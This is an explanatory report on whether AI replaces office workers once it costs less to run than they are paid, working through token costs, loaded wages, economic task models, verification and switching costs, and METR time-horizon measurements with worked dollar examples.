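# Does AI replace office workers once it costs less to run than they are paid?

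## The comparison between AI running cost and pay

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many office tasks, including drafting reports, cleaning up spreadsheets, answering customers and writing software. A company usually pays for a model by the amount of work it does, and pays an employee a salary. Both are ways of paying for finished tasks, so people compare them to forecast what will happen to office jobs. In its simplest form, a common forecast is that AI replaces a person on a task when running the AI costs less than the person's pay for that task. This report refers to that rule as the cost threshold.

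Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* sets out an "AI-Labor Cost Framework", in which a firm wants to replace workers on a task if an AI system could do the same task for less. The framework assumes that the AI is as accurate as the workers, so the only gain is the saving on labour. Its test case is computer vision, software that interprets images.

In 2026 a looser version spread among executives and investors, who began to ask when AI would cost more than staff. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quoted Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Two days later, Rogelberg's *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (2026) described the warning signs of a "tipping point" after which AI would be the economical choice. The investor Tunguz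 (2026) drew up scenarios for software engineers who cost $224,000 a year each. In the middle one, AI spending per engineer rises from 40% of pay in 2026 to 105% in 2028.

Brookings and the investors are watching for opposite changes in the cost of AI relative to pay. Under the cost threshold, replacement begins when the cost of AI falls below pay, while Tunguz's lines show it rising above pay. Both can happen at once, because the threshold applies to a single task and Tunguz's lines cover everything a worker does with AI in a year.

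### What an AI attempt costs

Providers charge for most business use by the token. ERE, a site for recruiters, describes a token as a word or a piece of one. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Inference is the work a trained model does each time someone uses it, and inference cost is the price of that work. The developer pays separately to train the model.

The arithmetic is short. For *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), researchers took the peak prices that the Chinese company DeepSeek listed for its V4 Pro model on 23 September 2026: $1.32 per million tokens of input (what the model reads) and $3.96 per million tokens of output (what it writes). So

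inference cost in dollars = (1.32 × input tokens + 3.96 × output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

At those rates a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about a third of a cent.

Office work, however, rarely ends with one answer, and companies increasingly give it to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools and little supervision. *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent scans the code, checks documentation, writes a patch and runs a test. When the test fails, it gathers more material and tries again. The provider bills for every step of what the developer sees as one task. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies and found that one widely used agent took an average of 46 turns and 14 minutes per task. At each turn the model typically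 rereads much of what came before, so input tokens pile up. At DeepSeek's prices, an agent that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 250,000 during a task would cost $1.98 for input and $0.99 for output, or just under $3.

Three dollars is at the low end of what long agent tasks cost. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models on AI research and development, the mean cost per task ranged from $3.9 for the cheapest model to $89.9 for the best-scoring one. Spending more often improves results only slightly. On one family of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. Those costs include unsuccessful attempts but exclude simulation and infrastructure, so a company's actual bill can be higher than even a carefully measured inference cost.

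### What a worker's time costs

An employer pays more for a worker than the salary. The fully loaded cost also includes payroll taxes, benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions, and overheads such as office space. Published comparisons usually estimate a worker's cost per task by multiplying the occupation's hourly wage by the hours the task takes and by a factor that covers benefits. Lu and colleagues use this formula with US government wage data and a benefits multiplier of 1.3.

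A multiplier of 1.3 is about right for a salaried office worker, though it doesn't cover office space. The official figures initially suggest a higher one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers in the United States spent $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages, a ratio of 1.43. But the Bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, whereas an annual salary already covers holidays and sick days. For full-time workers, the total was $54.00 per hour, including $36.97 in wages and $4.40 in paid leave. Dividing that total by wages plus paid leave gives 1.31. The same calculation for managers and professionals, from the Bureau's *Table 2. Civilian workers by occupational and industry group* for June 2024, also gives 1.31.

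The estimates of hours are much less certain. Lu and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each task would take a professional, then asked practitioners to correct the estimates. The practitioners cut the software engineering total from 2,458 hours to 946, largely because a person would reuse code from one task in the next. They raised the estimate for a set of clinical research tasks by half. Across all 94 tasks, the corrections removed a quarter of the hours. By comparison, varying the benefits multipliers changed the total value by only about 9%.

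Some studies estimate the human cost more simply. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) multiplies a call-centre wage of $20.59 an hour by six minutes to get $2.06 per customer request, not counting benefits. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) uses what people charged for the work instead of wages and hours. They charged $24.79 per task on average, while an agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another.

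### A $120 task

Everything that follows uses the example of an office worker who earns $90,000 a year. Multiplying that salary by 1.3 gives a fully loaded cost of $117,000, or $60 an hour over 1,950 working hours (39 hours a week for 50 weeks). A two-hour task therefore costs the employer $120.

An AI agent attempts the same task for $3. The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of a human doing it, here $3 ÷ $120, or 2.5%. This is far below the cost threshold, which is a ratio of 100%.

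The $60 figure is probably a little low. A worker with more leave might work 1,800 hours, which would raise it to $65, and the multiplier leaves out rent and equipment. Neither correction matters much, because the agent's cost would have to rise to forty times its current level to match the worker's.

Changing the model or the country affects the cost ratio much more. With a model that cost $90 per attempt, the ratio would be 75%. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 office tasks in China that took people 2.32 hours on average, slightly longer than the task in the example. The tasks' average market price was $6.86, so the same $3 attempt would have a cost ratio of 44%.

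### Tasks, jobs and annual bills

The example concerns a single task, but a job usually involves many. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*), an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation.

Brookings gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their work, so the bakery spends about $14,000 a year on it. A vision system to do the checking would cost far more than that. Even if the system were free, the bakery would still have five bakers, each with 6% of their time freed for other work.

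The same holds for the $90,000 worker. Suppose the two-hour task comes up once a week. Over 50 weeks it takes 100 hours of the worker's time and costs $6,000, while an agent could make one attempt each week for a total of $150, or 2.5% as much. But the employer still pays the full $90,000 salary. It gains only if the worker does something useful with the 100 hours, or if it can combine the hours freed from about twenty workers and employ one fewer.

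It also implies very little about the size of the company's AI bill. At $3 an attempt, the bill for our worker would match the full $117,000 only after 39,000 attempts in a year, or 20 in every working hour. Each attempt could still cost less than having the worker do the same task. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should be using at least $250,000 worth of tokens (Buntz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*). He was describing a spending target for engineers who keep their jobs. So when executives report AI bills above salaries, those bills reflect how heavily their staff use AI, and are no evidence that the staff could have done any particular task for less.

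Rogelberg's article cites an earlier MIT study in support of Catanzaro's experience, but the two concern different costs. The study, which is the research behind the Brookings framework, found automation worthwhile for only 23% of vision work. Its main expense was building and customising a vision system for each firm, whereas Catanzaro was talking about a team's computing bill. A company that rents a general-purpose model by the token avoids much of the building cost, and the popular version of the cost threshold leaves that cost out.

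### Three claims in one rule

The idea that AI replaces office workers once it costs less to run than they are paid combines three claims: that AI is cheaper, that a firm would gain by switching to it, and that the firm will switch soon. People who cite AI's low running cost relative to pay often infer each claim from the one before it without noticing.

Whether AI costs less than a human worker can be measured, and on many tasks it already does. All the models Zhou and colleagues tested were cheaper and faster than the human workers.

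A lower running cost doesn't guarantee that a firm would gain. In the same test, the best model scored 17.91 for the quality of its work and the people scored 27.79, under a strict marking scheme that took points off for damage a user would have to repair. If someone has to check and redo a $3 attempt, the total cost is more than $3. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on what agents cost and deliver, warns that a cheaper run can raise total spending if it leads to more rework. Setting up a system also costs money. In the Brookings study, 80% of vision tasks were technically possible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, were worth automating once the researchers had counted the cost of customisation. Li and colleagues argue that the cheapest arrangement is often to let AI do part of a task and keep a worker for the rest. In that case, a very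 low cost ratio would change how the work is divided without replacing the worker.

The rule's claim about timing makes it a forecast, but that claim has the least support. Brookings expects large firms to automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate "in the years immediately ahead", which could mean two years or eight. A ratio of 2.5% doesn't show when this will happen. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, says AI has to become "both cheaper and more predictable at scale", and the ratio doesn't measure predictability. If Lee is right, a firm's AI costs could stay well below the threshold for years while it waits for AI to become more predictable.

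### What each kind of evidence can test

Benchmarks, which set models standard tasks and score the results, come closest to testing whether AI is cheaper. The better ones record what a model and a person each cost for the same work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, also estimates the cost of having an expert review the model's output and take over when it fails. But benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, with no messy environment to navigate. Price records can show whether the $3 is likely to fall or rise.

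Economic models estimate the gain to the firm by calculating what a cost-minimising company would do at given prices. They are only as reliable as their assumptions about how accurate the AI is and how much it costs to set up. Experiments with workers are a useful check because they can measure both the time the AI saves and the time people spend correcting it.

The timing of replacement is harder to establish. Company accounts show that a firm is buying AI, but not whether it is using AI to replace its staff or to equip them. Studies of how organisations adopted earlier technologies can suggest how long the delay might be, provided AI resembles those technologies. Employment data comes closest to showing replacement, but it is poor evidence of the cause. By late April 2026, the tracking site Layoffs.fyi had counted more than 92,000 job cuts in the technology industry that year, in the same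 weeks that executives were complaining that AI cost more than their employees.

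## Economic models of when a firm hands a task to AI

Economists were modelling the handover of tasks to machines well before language models existed. Their standard account, the task model, treats production as a list of tasks. A firm gives each task either to workers or to capital, which covers machines and software. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, put that choice at the centre of their explanation of recent changes in US employment. The rule for making it, which *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) sets out explicitly, compares two unit costs:

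cost with labour = wage ÷ output per worker

cost with capital = cost of using the capital ÷ output per unit of capital

The economists' rule divides the cost of labour and of capital by their productivity, and the task goes to whichever is cheaper. The $60-an-hour worker from the earlier example finishes half of a two-hour task each hour, so the cost with labour is $120. If every $3 attempt by the agent produced a usable result, the cost with capital would be $3. The popular cost threshold leaves out the division by productivity, which makes it a special case of the economists' rule in which the agent never fails.

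The task model also makes simplifying assumptions. As *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) restates it, either labour or capital can do a task, but the two can't share it. The model also assumes that handing over one task doesn't affect how well the others are done. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) lists three ways technology can change work besides automation: it can make workers more productive at the tasks they already do, improve existing capital, or create new tasks. Cheaper AI might have any of these effects in a company, but the cost threshold accounts only for replacement.

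Most later models keep the comparison of unit costs and add something to it.

### The cost of an accepted result

The simplest correction is for failed attempts. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol and colleagues define the expected cost of one correct answer as

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

If each attempt costs $3, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time needs 1.43 attempts on average, so a correct result costs $3 ÷ 0.7, or $4.29. If the agent can never do the task, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues then compare the options for each problem, including a human expert whom they assume to be right almost every time, and take the cheapest.

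Dividing a model's cost by its success rate can change which model looks cheap. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a buyer who could use either a human expert or GPT-4o mini, one of the cheapest models per token, would have paid $14.67 per problem. A buyer who could use either the expert or o1, which cost far more per token, would have paid $2.85. These models are now old, but the same calculation applies to current ones.

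The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A 70% success rate could mean that the agent has a 70% chance on every task each time it tries, or that it always completes seven tasks in ten and never completes the other three. In the second case, a company could pay for retries on the other three forever. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring success separately for each problem, but a company with a new task usually doesn't know which case applies.

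For office work there is a bigger omission, because someone has to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Marking a maths problem against an answer key costs almost nothing, but checking a draft contract takes a person's time. If a person reviews every output and redoes the failures, the formula becomes

cost per accepted result = attempt + review + (failure rate × cost of redoing the task) + expected cost of undetected errors

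Suppose that reviewing the agent's work takes our worker 20 minutes, or $20, and that the agent fails 30% of the time. The worker catches every failure and redoes the task from scratch for $120. The average cost per accepted result is $3 for inference, $20 for review and $36 for redoing failed tasks, or $59 in total. This is about half of what the task costs without the agent, but about twenty times the inference cost.

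| Case | Attempt | Review | Redoing failures | Undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.00 | $20 | $36 | $0 | $59.00 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | $0.30 | $20 | $36 | $0 | $56.30 |
| Success rate of 90% | $3.00 | $20 | $12 | $0 | $35.00 |
| Undetected errors | $3.00 | $20 | $36 | $100 | $159.00 |

For comparison, having the worker do the task alone costs $120. Making inference ten times cheaper saves only $2.70, about as much as raising the success rate from 70% to a little over 72%. So once AI is cheap, further price cuts have little effect on whether a company should use it.

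In the starting case, the company can also gain from an agent that often fails. Trying the agent and checking its work costs $23, so the company gains as long as more than 19% of attempts succeed. At a 70% success rate, it gains as long as the review takes less than 81 minutes. Actual success rates and review times vary widely across kinds of work.

Undetected errors can reverse the result. If one task in fifty contained an undetected mistake that cost $5,000, the expected cost of errors would be $100 per task. The agent would then cost $159 per task, more than the worker, even though its inference cost is still 2.5% of the worker's pay. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the cost of errors the agent makes beyond those the worker would have made.

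A company can use some AI outputs without reviewing them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a rule that releases some outputs and escalates the other tasks to human experts, with a statistical guarantee that the results meet the organisation's quality standard. Escalating every task would meet any standard but automate nothing. If experts do the escalated tasks from scratch at $120 each, this approach costs less than reviewing every output, at $59 per task, once the company can safely release more than about 53% of outputs. The company also has to pay experts to evaluate a sample of outputs first. The paper proves that this evaluation requires a minimum amount of effort, which rises as the company demands more confidence or leaves itself a smaller margin on quality.

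### Risk and seniority

Undetected errors are one of several risks that a company takes on when it changes who does a task. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add risk to both sides of the comparison. Moving a task from a person to an AI agent lowers the organisation's cost if and only if

AI cost + λ × AI risk < human cost + λ × human risk

λ converts risk into money and reflects how much the organisation minds risk. AI risk is a weighted sum of reliability, compliance and reputational risk. Human risk includes mistakes, absence and staff turnover. In our example the AI saves $61 per task before accounting for risk, so the company should switch only if it values the extra risk at less than that. A hospital and a marketing agency with identical costs could reasonably make opposite choices because they weigh risk differently.

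Banerjee and colleagues also consider where in an organisation AI would save the most. In their model, each step up the hierarchy multiplies a person's cost. With three layers of managers and a 30% increase per layer, the most senior manager costs 2.2 times as much as a front-line worker, so replacing that manager would save more. But senior roles carry more responsibility, which makes handing them to AI less feasible. They multiply the incentive to replace someone by the feasibility of doing so, and show that the product can be highest for middle managers. This happens only if, moving down from the top, feasibility rises quickly at first and then levels off relative to the savings. They assume this pattern rather than derive it from their cost equations.

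In the model, a more skilled front-line worker can be more exposed to replacement, because skilled workers cost more while the AI costs the same. The model assumes that a finished task is worth the same whoever does it. If the more skilled worker also does better work, the extra pay may be worth it, and the result may not hold.

The results about skill and seniority also assume that AI costs rise no faster with capability than labor costs rise with skill, and that AI costs rise no faster than labor costs up the hierarchy. The basic inequality doesn't depend on this assumption. Its weakness is that nobody has measured λ or the risk weights. If a company keeps its workers even though AI is much cheaper, one can always say that its λ must be high. Banerjee and colleagues suggest measuring risk from audit findings, compliance incidents and records of staff errors, but they don't do it. Until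 someone does, the inequality is more useful for explaining decisions afterwards than for predicting them.

The model is even less informative about timing. Because costs in it are linear and switching is free, the whole task moves to AI as soon as the inequality holds. The paper states that this is a property of the model, not a forecast of how quickly companies will act.

### Work that costs too much to check

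Review took 20 minutes in our example, but some work is much harder to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task depends on how complex it is, and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

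Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait to learn how work turned out as a cost, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it in the meantime. A programmer finds out within milliseconds whether code compiles, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was wise. Experienced people can judge the likely outcome sooner, which lowers the cost, but they also charge more.

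All tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether automation costs less than the wage and whether verification costs more than the firm is willing to spend.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Our $120 task is in the safe industrial zone if the company is willing to spend $20 on checking. A five-year plan for entering a new market might also cost $3 to draft, but it would probably be in the runaway risk zone.

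Catalini and colleagues argue that many companies will use AI even for work that is too expensive to check, because they get the savings while others bear much of the harm. Suppose the $100 of expected errors in our example falls on customers who have no way to claim it back. A company that skips the review then pays $3, against $120 for the worker. The crude cost threshold describes this company's incentive quite well, even though the arrangement is bad overall. High verification costs could therefore slow replacement or just make it more dangerous, depending on who is liable.

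They also expect verification to become harder as AI takes over junior work, because people become good reviewers by doing routine tasks first. In the model, long-run experience equals time spent on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If experience fell by half and reviewers' pay stayed the same, the $20 review would cost $40, and an accepted result would cost $79.

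Much of this follows from the assumptions of Catalini and colleagues, who take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. In their model, computing power can grow without limit but human experience can't, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can check is bound to widen. They also assume that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the two share blind spots, and they represent this with a penalty whose size they don't estimate. The argument is weaker wherever checking gets cheaper, as it already has for some code because of software tests. Catalini and colleagues also recommend better monitoring and record-keeping to shorten the time it takes to find out whether work was done correctly.

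### Fixed costs and the 23% figure

The example so far ignores the cost of setting up a system. That cost is central to the 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that only 23% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating.

According to Brookings, the researchers went through the O\*NET database by hand and found 414 tasks that computer vision could replace in some way. They surveyed people who do those tasks about how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing used to train it. They compared this cost with the pay that went to each task, using official wage data for 2022.

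The results depended heavily on the size of the firm, because a large firm can spread the cost of a system over more work. The researchers use the term "minimum viable scale" for the point at which the system becomes cheaper than workers. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. About 36% of US jobs outside farming included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating.

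A company that rents a language model avoids much of this building cost, so the 23% is a historical estimate and not evidence about current language models, although Rogelberg's article used it that way. The researchers also estimated that automation would be worthwhile for as much as 88% of vision pay if a provider served a whole industry at competitive prices. That scenario is more relevant because it is closer to today's market, but neither figure measures what a language model costs today.

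The study's reasoning is still useful. According to the study, vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects. A company that rents a model still has to connect it to the company's records and teach it the company's procedures. A small company may find that this work costs more than the model saves.

Li and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, returned to computer vision in 2026 and allowed firms to automate part of a task. Using 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 experts, they found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for an individual firm, and that most of the saving came from partial automation. Accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it approaches perfection, so a firm does better to stop short of that and have people handle the rest. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, by contrast, the whole task goes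 to the cheapest option.

The case for partial automation is weaker when many firms share the cost of accuracy. Li and colleagues found that under shared deployment, firms that adopt AI typically leave only a small share of the task to workers. They also expect the share that is economically viable to automate to be considerably larger once language models are included. Firms share language models in this way, so how much of a task they leave to people probably depends more on the models' failures and the cost of checking than on what a single firm can afford to spend on accuracy.

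### Switching costs and the value of waiting

Suppose a company employs forty people like our worker, and each does the two-hour task once a week. That makes 2,000 tasks a year. To use the agent, the company has to spend $200,000 connecting it to company records, rewriting procedures and training people to review the output. The company then saves $61 on each task, or $122,000 a year, and recovers its money in about 1.6 years.

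If the system is obsolete after one year, the company loses $78,000. The cost ratio is 2.5% whether the system lasts one year or ten, so the company can't use the ratio alone to decide whether to go ahead.

The company could also wait for AI to improve, but each year of waiting would cost it $122,000 in lost savings. Even a tenfold cut in inference prices would save only another $5,400 a year. Raising the success rate from 70% to 90% would save another $48,000 a year, but the company would need two and a half years of that extra saving to make up for one year of delay. If it could swap the better model into a system it had already built, it would get the improvement without waiting.

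Waiting makes more sense when the redesign is likely to get cheaper. If next year's agents needed only $50,000 of setup work, the company would save $150,000 by waiting and lose $122,000. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay adoption, especially if companies expect new systems to make their current redesigns unnecessary. Banerjee and colleagues leave out this effect by assuming that switching costs are negligible, and the cost threshold also omits it.

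### Tasks that depend on each other

These calculations all treat the two-hour task as if it stood alone. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps that must all be finished. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

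If checking one attempt takes *t* minutes and AI succeeds with probability *q*, the expected checking time for a single step is *t* ÷ *q*, because the person keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. For a chain of steps, the probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the steps' success probabilities, but the person checks only once per attempt.

In one of their examples, which we can read in minutes, there are three steps:

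| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI | AI success rate | Expected checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, the person only does the 4-minute check at the end. The chain succeeds in about 26% of attempts, so it takes an average of 3.9 attempts and 15.6 minutes of checking. This arrangement takes the least of the person's time even though AI fails one of the steps 70% of the time, because having the person do that step would take longer than the average of almost three restarts.

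This example depends on AI being nearly free to run. Demirer and colleagues set the running cost to zero, as if the firm had already paid for a subscription. At our worker's rate of $1 a minute, the chain is the best option only if each attempt costs less than about $6. Above that, it is cheaper for the person to do all three steps by hand. Running costs can therefore matter a good deal when a process relies on repeated attempts. The example also assumes that failures are independent and that the final check catches any earlier mistake without taking longer.

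The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the fastest option is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. A company with the second order would therefore use AI for half the steps, while a company with the first wouldn't use it at all, even though the tasks and the price of AI are the same.

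As a result, adoption can come in jumps. Improvements in AI may change little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then several steps switch to AI at once. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find in data on AI use that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that it is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. For most occupations they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but the patterns also appear in business processes that practitioners had documented. The evidence is correlational, and people who use AI for one step might keep using it for the next out of habit.

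Chaining concerns the cost of getting work done, while O-ring models concern its quality. The economist Michael Kremer introduced these models in 1993, and they are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the parts are multiplied together to give the quality of the whole, so one bad part can ruin everything. The newsletter writer aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who misses some of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is sometimes off the beat.

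*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks, where the overall quality of the work is the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has five tasks and the worker does each at 90% of the ideal quality, so overall quality is 59%. If a machine does one task at 85%, and the extra time lets the worker raise the other four to 93%, overall quality rises to 64%. If the machine managed only 70%, with the other four still at 93%, overall quality would fall to 52%, and the company might be worse off even if the machine were free.

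Gans and Goldfarb show that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, and that partial automation can raise workers' income by making their remaining tasks more valuable. Comparing costs on a single task would miss both effects. They conclude that measures that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

In weak-link models, the extreme case of dependence between tasks, the worst or slowest task alone determines output. If an insurer can draft 100 claim decisions a day but its managers can approve only 40, making drafting free and instant would still leave it with 40 decisions a day. The insurer could employ fewer people to draft decisions, but it would have to speed up approvals to increase output.

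### Pay comes in whole jobs

Even when tasks are independent, a company doesn't pay a worker separately for each one. The $61 saving in our example is mostly the worker's time. The worker used to spend two hours on the task, and now spends 20 minutes on review and an average of 36 minutes redoing failures. That frees 64 minutes, worth $64, and the agent costs $3.

The company frees about 2,130 hours a year across 2,000 tasks, slightly more than one full-time job. But those hours are spread across forty people, who each gain about an hour a week. If nothing else changes, the company still pays forty salaries. It has also spent $200,000 on the redesign and pays $6,000 a year for the agent, so it won't recover its investment in 1.6 years, or ever, unless the freed hours produce something of value.

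Companies can, however, regroup tasks into new jobs. If the company reorganises the work so that thirty-nine people can do it, it saves one worker's fully loaded cost of $117,000. After paying for the agent, it keeps $111,000 a year and recovers the $200,000 in 1.8 years, only slightly later than originally calculated. A growing company could do this without dismissing anyone, by hiring one fewer person than planned.

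Demirer and colleagues model a firm's choices in the short run and the long run. In the short run, the firm takes its jobs and wages as fixed and chooses only where to use AI. In the long run, it can also change which tasks make up each job. A broader job requires more skills and therefore higher pay, while splitting work between more people means more handovers. AI reduces the skill that some tasks require, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make handovers cheaper. They conclude that jobs could become broader or narrower, and they don't estimate how many years the long run takes.

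Regrouping is also harder for small companies. If five people do the task each week, the agent would free about 270 hours a year, or one-seventh of a job. The company would need to find similar savings in several other tasks before it could cut a position, even though the agent costs it the same $3 per attempt.

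## Benchmark measurements of AI cost on software tasks

The $3 cost per attempt in these examples is an assumption. Checking it requires tasks that both people and agents have done, with a record of what each attempt cost. The best such records are for software tasks, because a computer can usually test whether the work is right. Most of these records come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

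### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by their time horizon, the length of tasks they complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The agent typically finishes several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working.

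To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score.

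METR times people who know little about a project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need only 40 minutes. At $60 an hour, that person would cost $40 instead of $120, and a $3 AI attempt would cost 7.5% as much as the human work instead of 2.5%. Comparisons based on these tasks therefore make AI look cheaper than it is relative to experienced staff.

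Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and have grown faster since. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

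### Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizons don't include cost. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents keep spending until their results stop improving. Horizons could therefore grow even as agents became more expensive than the people they might replace.

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to find out whether this was happening. He calculated an hourly cost for each model:

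hourly cost = budget per task needed to reach a time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

Horizons are measured in hours of human work, so a model that needs a budget of $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 per hour of that work. This hourly cost stays the same if budgets and horizons both triple each year, but it rises if budgets grow faster than horizons, making the best models less competitive with people even as they become able to do longer tasks.

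Ord worked from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against spending per task, because METR's total spending on a model is often far more than it needs to be. He marked two points on each model's curve. At the sweet spot, the hourly cost is lowest, and 10% more spending buys 10% more task length. At the saturation point, 10% more spending buys only 1% more. Ord admits that the 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where each curve visibly flattens.

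| Who does the work | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Any task length | $120 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

The figures for GPT-5 imply a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long requires nearly 25 times the budget. For o3, they imply about $525 per task at the full horizon, where the agent would still fail half the time.

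Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects real-world use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. If so, the cost threshold would be a useful guide to timing, because companies would wait for the price of agents to fall below workers' pay even after agents could do the task.

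Ord advises against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from the price of o1, an expensive earlier model, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. Much of the upward trend also depends on these estimates, because o3 and GPT-5 have the highest costs in his data. Epoch AI objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how quickly the price of a given ability falls afterwards.

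### Longer tasks or more computing per task

An agent can cost more to run because it does longer tasks or because it uses more computing on tasks of the same length. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that only the extra computing makes AI less competitive. If an agent moves from two-hour tasks at $3 to eight-hour tasks at $12, the bill quadruples but stays at 2.5% of the cost of human labour. If it instead uses $12 of computing on the same two-hour tasks, the share rises to 10%.

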